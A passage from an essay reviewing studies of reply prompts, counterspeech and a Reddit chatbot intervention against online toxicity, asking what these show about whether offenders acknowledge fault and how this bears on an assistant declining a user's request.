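All the replies described so far arrived after the insult. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports on a prompt that Twitter displayed before a user's reply was posted. Over six weeks in 2021, the company enrolled 219,052 users and assigned half of them to the prompt. When a user in that half tried to send a reply that software judged offensive, Twitter displayed the draft and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could send, edit or delete it.

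Users sent 69 percent of these drafts unchanged, edited 22 percent and deleted 9 percent. In a sample of 100 edits, 37 made the reply less offensive, 60 left it equally offensive and 3 made it more offensive. Eighteen only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. Altogether, about one prompt in six led to a deleted or milder reply.

Over the whole trial, users in the prompt group sent 6.4 percent fewer offensive replies than the control group. The total number of replies didn't detectably change, so the prompt doesn't seem to have driven people away. However, the same software chose which drafts to interrupt and counted the offensive replies, so it may have missed replies from people who learned to disguise their swearing. As users saw more prompts, they became more likely to send a draft unchanged.

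A pause can prevent harm without any acknowledgment of fault. Someone who types an insult in anger may calm down ten seconds later, or remember that their manager reads Twitter, and decide not to post it. The other person then never sees the insult, and nobody has admitted a fault. Katsaros and colleagues didn't study why people changed their drafts. They had expected users to regret fewer tweets and therefore delete fewer, but deletions stayed the same.

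### Agreement, caution and silence

Suppose a man who used a slur every day stops after a reproach. He may have realized that it hurts people, but he may also fear losing his account, have switched to a spelling the researchers' software misses, or have moved to a site where nobody objects. The count of slurs falls by the same amount in every case, so it shows compliance, or something close to it, but not that he accepted the reason for the reproach.

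Some men tweeted too little afterwards to measure, because they had closed or hidden their accounts or Twitter had banned them. Munger counted them as having stopped using the slur. That makes sense if the aim is to spare people on Twitter from abuse, but a man who closes his account in a rage hasn't acknowledged anything. When Munger assumed that these men hadn't changed, the effect was only slightly smaller, so the way he counted them doesn't explain his result. He left open whether the reproach changed anyone's prejudices or their behaviour offline.

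The share of posts that are offensive matters as well as the number. Someone who used to write 100 comments a week, five of them insulting, and now writes 60, three of them insulting, insults fewer people but is as likely as before to insult anyone he talks to. Hemphill and colleagues found that frequent insulters posted fewer insults, but that the share of their comments that were insulting didn't fall. They suggest that these users may have become less active without becoming less antisocial.

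A much larger trial has the same ambiguity. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, studied 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had engaged with ethnic hate speech. They assigned about half to receive a short video in which Nigerian celebrities gave a positive message and accused nobody. Hateful posts fell by 2.5 percent, and most of the reduction lasted for four months after the campaign. But posts of all kinds fell by 4.6 percent. The difference between the two figures could be chance, so there is no sign that hate became a smaller share of users' posts.

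Leaving a forum is similarly hard to interpret. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (Lee, 2024) describes a University of Southern California study in which polite objections did little to reduce people's engagement with hate-focused forums, while hostile ones reduced it more. Someone driven out by insults may still hold the same views, and may now have a grievance as well.

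An apology to the person insulted would be better evidence of acknowledgment than a month without slurs, but Munger, Bilewicz et al., and Bär et al. didn't count apologies. Even deleting a post is ambiguous evidence, since people also delete posts to avoid trouble.

### Other readers and disguised machines

A public reply can do good even if its target ignores it, because other people read it. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 753 replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Where the original tweet had at least ten views, users engaged with it over 20 percent less. On theories of blame as a signal, this is a success even if the person who posted the tweet didn't change his mind, and the refugees may benefit if fewer people spread the attack.

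An audience may also make it harder to admit a fault. Someone who deletes a post after a public rebuke visibly backs down, which might be why Bär and colleagues saw fewer deletions after appeals to empathy. But deletions didn't fall after the generic warning, which was equally public, so the audience can't be the whole explanation. Munger's tweets had a smaller audience, since only the man who had posted the offensive tweet and anyone who opened it could see them, but the sender's status still seems to have mattered.

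Several of these trials depended on people believing that a person was speaking. Bilewicz and colleagues bought an account with a history, delayed its replies by a few minutes and had a researcher post from it about octopuses and jazz albums. Only three of Munger's 242 subjects accused his accounts of being bots. So these results show how people react to objections from a stranger they think is human, and an openly artificial assistant might get less attention or provoke less anger. The newer trials, by Hemphill and colleagues and by Bär and colleagues, didn't vary the sender's apparent race or following, so they don't test Munger's finding about status.

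### A private conversation with a chatbot

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested private conversations with a chatbot that was openly identified as one. They worked with the moderators of seven Reddit forums, who had removed toxic comments, and invited the people who had written those comments to take part without payment. About 12 percent agreed, giving 893 participants. Some formed a control group that had no contact with the chatbot. The others had 553 conversations with it, typically of about three messages from each side.

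In the first wave, the chatbot asked people why they had written the removed comment. Many defended themselves, often saying the other person deserved it or the chatbot didn't know the context. Some found it condescending. In the second wave, the chatbot asked more generally what makes an online conversation productive, or about something they had done online that they weren't proud of.

| | First wave | Second wave |
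|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |

The general questions may have worked better, but the invitation had changed too, and people who accept a vague invitation to discuss their online habits may already be more reflective. Many later participants also talked to a newer model.

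Some of the self-reflection was real acknowledgment. One participant first justified a comment by describing what the other man had said, then agreed with the chatbot and admitted having "said something I shouldn't have". Others recognized their behaviour and didn't mind it, including one who enjoyed being able to "vent out vitriol" from behind a keyboard. Many of the defensive replies in the first wave also count as uptake.

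Yet over the following month, Foote and colleagues found no significant difference in toxicity between the control group and the participants who had talked to the chatbot, whichever approach it used. Participants with a more hostile history were less likely to have a good conversation with the chatbot, so its best conversations may have been with people who seldom insulted anyone. A small improvement could have gone undetected, but the result is a reason not to treat remorse expressed to a chatbot as evidence of how someone will behave later.

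This trial is the closest to Martin's situation, since he would also be talking privately to something he knows is a machine. The assistant has no race or followers to impress him with, and could only claim them by deceiving him. It can make him pause, because a refusal delays him whether or not it includes a reason. If he asked for the reviews at five in the morning, he may no longer want them a few hours later.

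The comparison fails in other respects. Martin came to the assistant because he wanted something, and he will see its reason even if he would never have volunteered for a talk about his conduct. Foote and colleagues were also trying to change a habit that can return whenever someone is provoked online. Martin has a single plan he hasn't yet carried out, so a conversation might be enough to make him drop it even if it wouldn't keep him calmer for a month.
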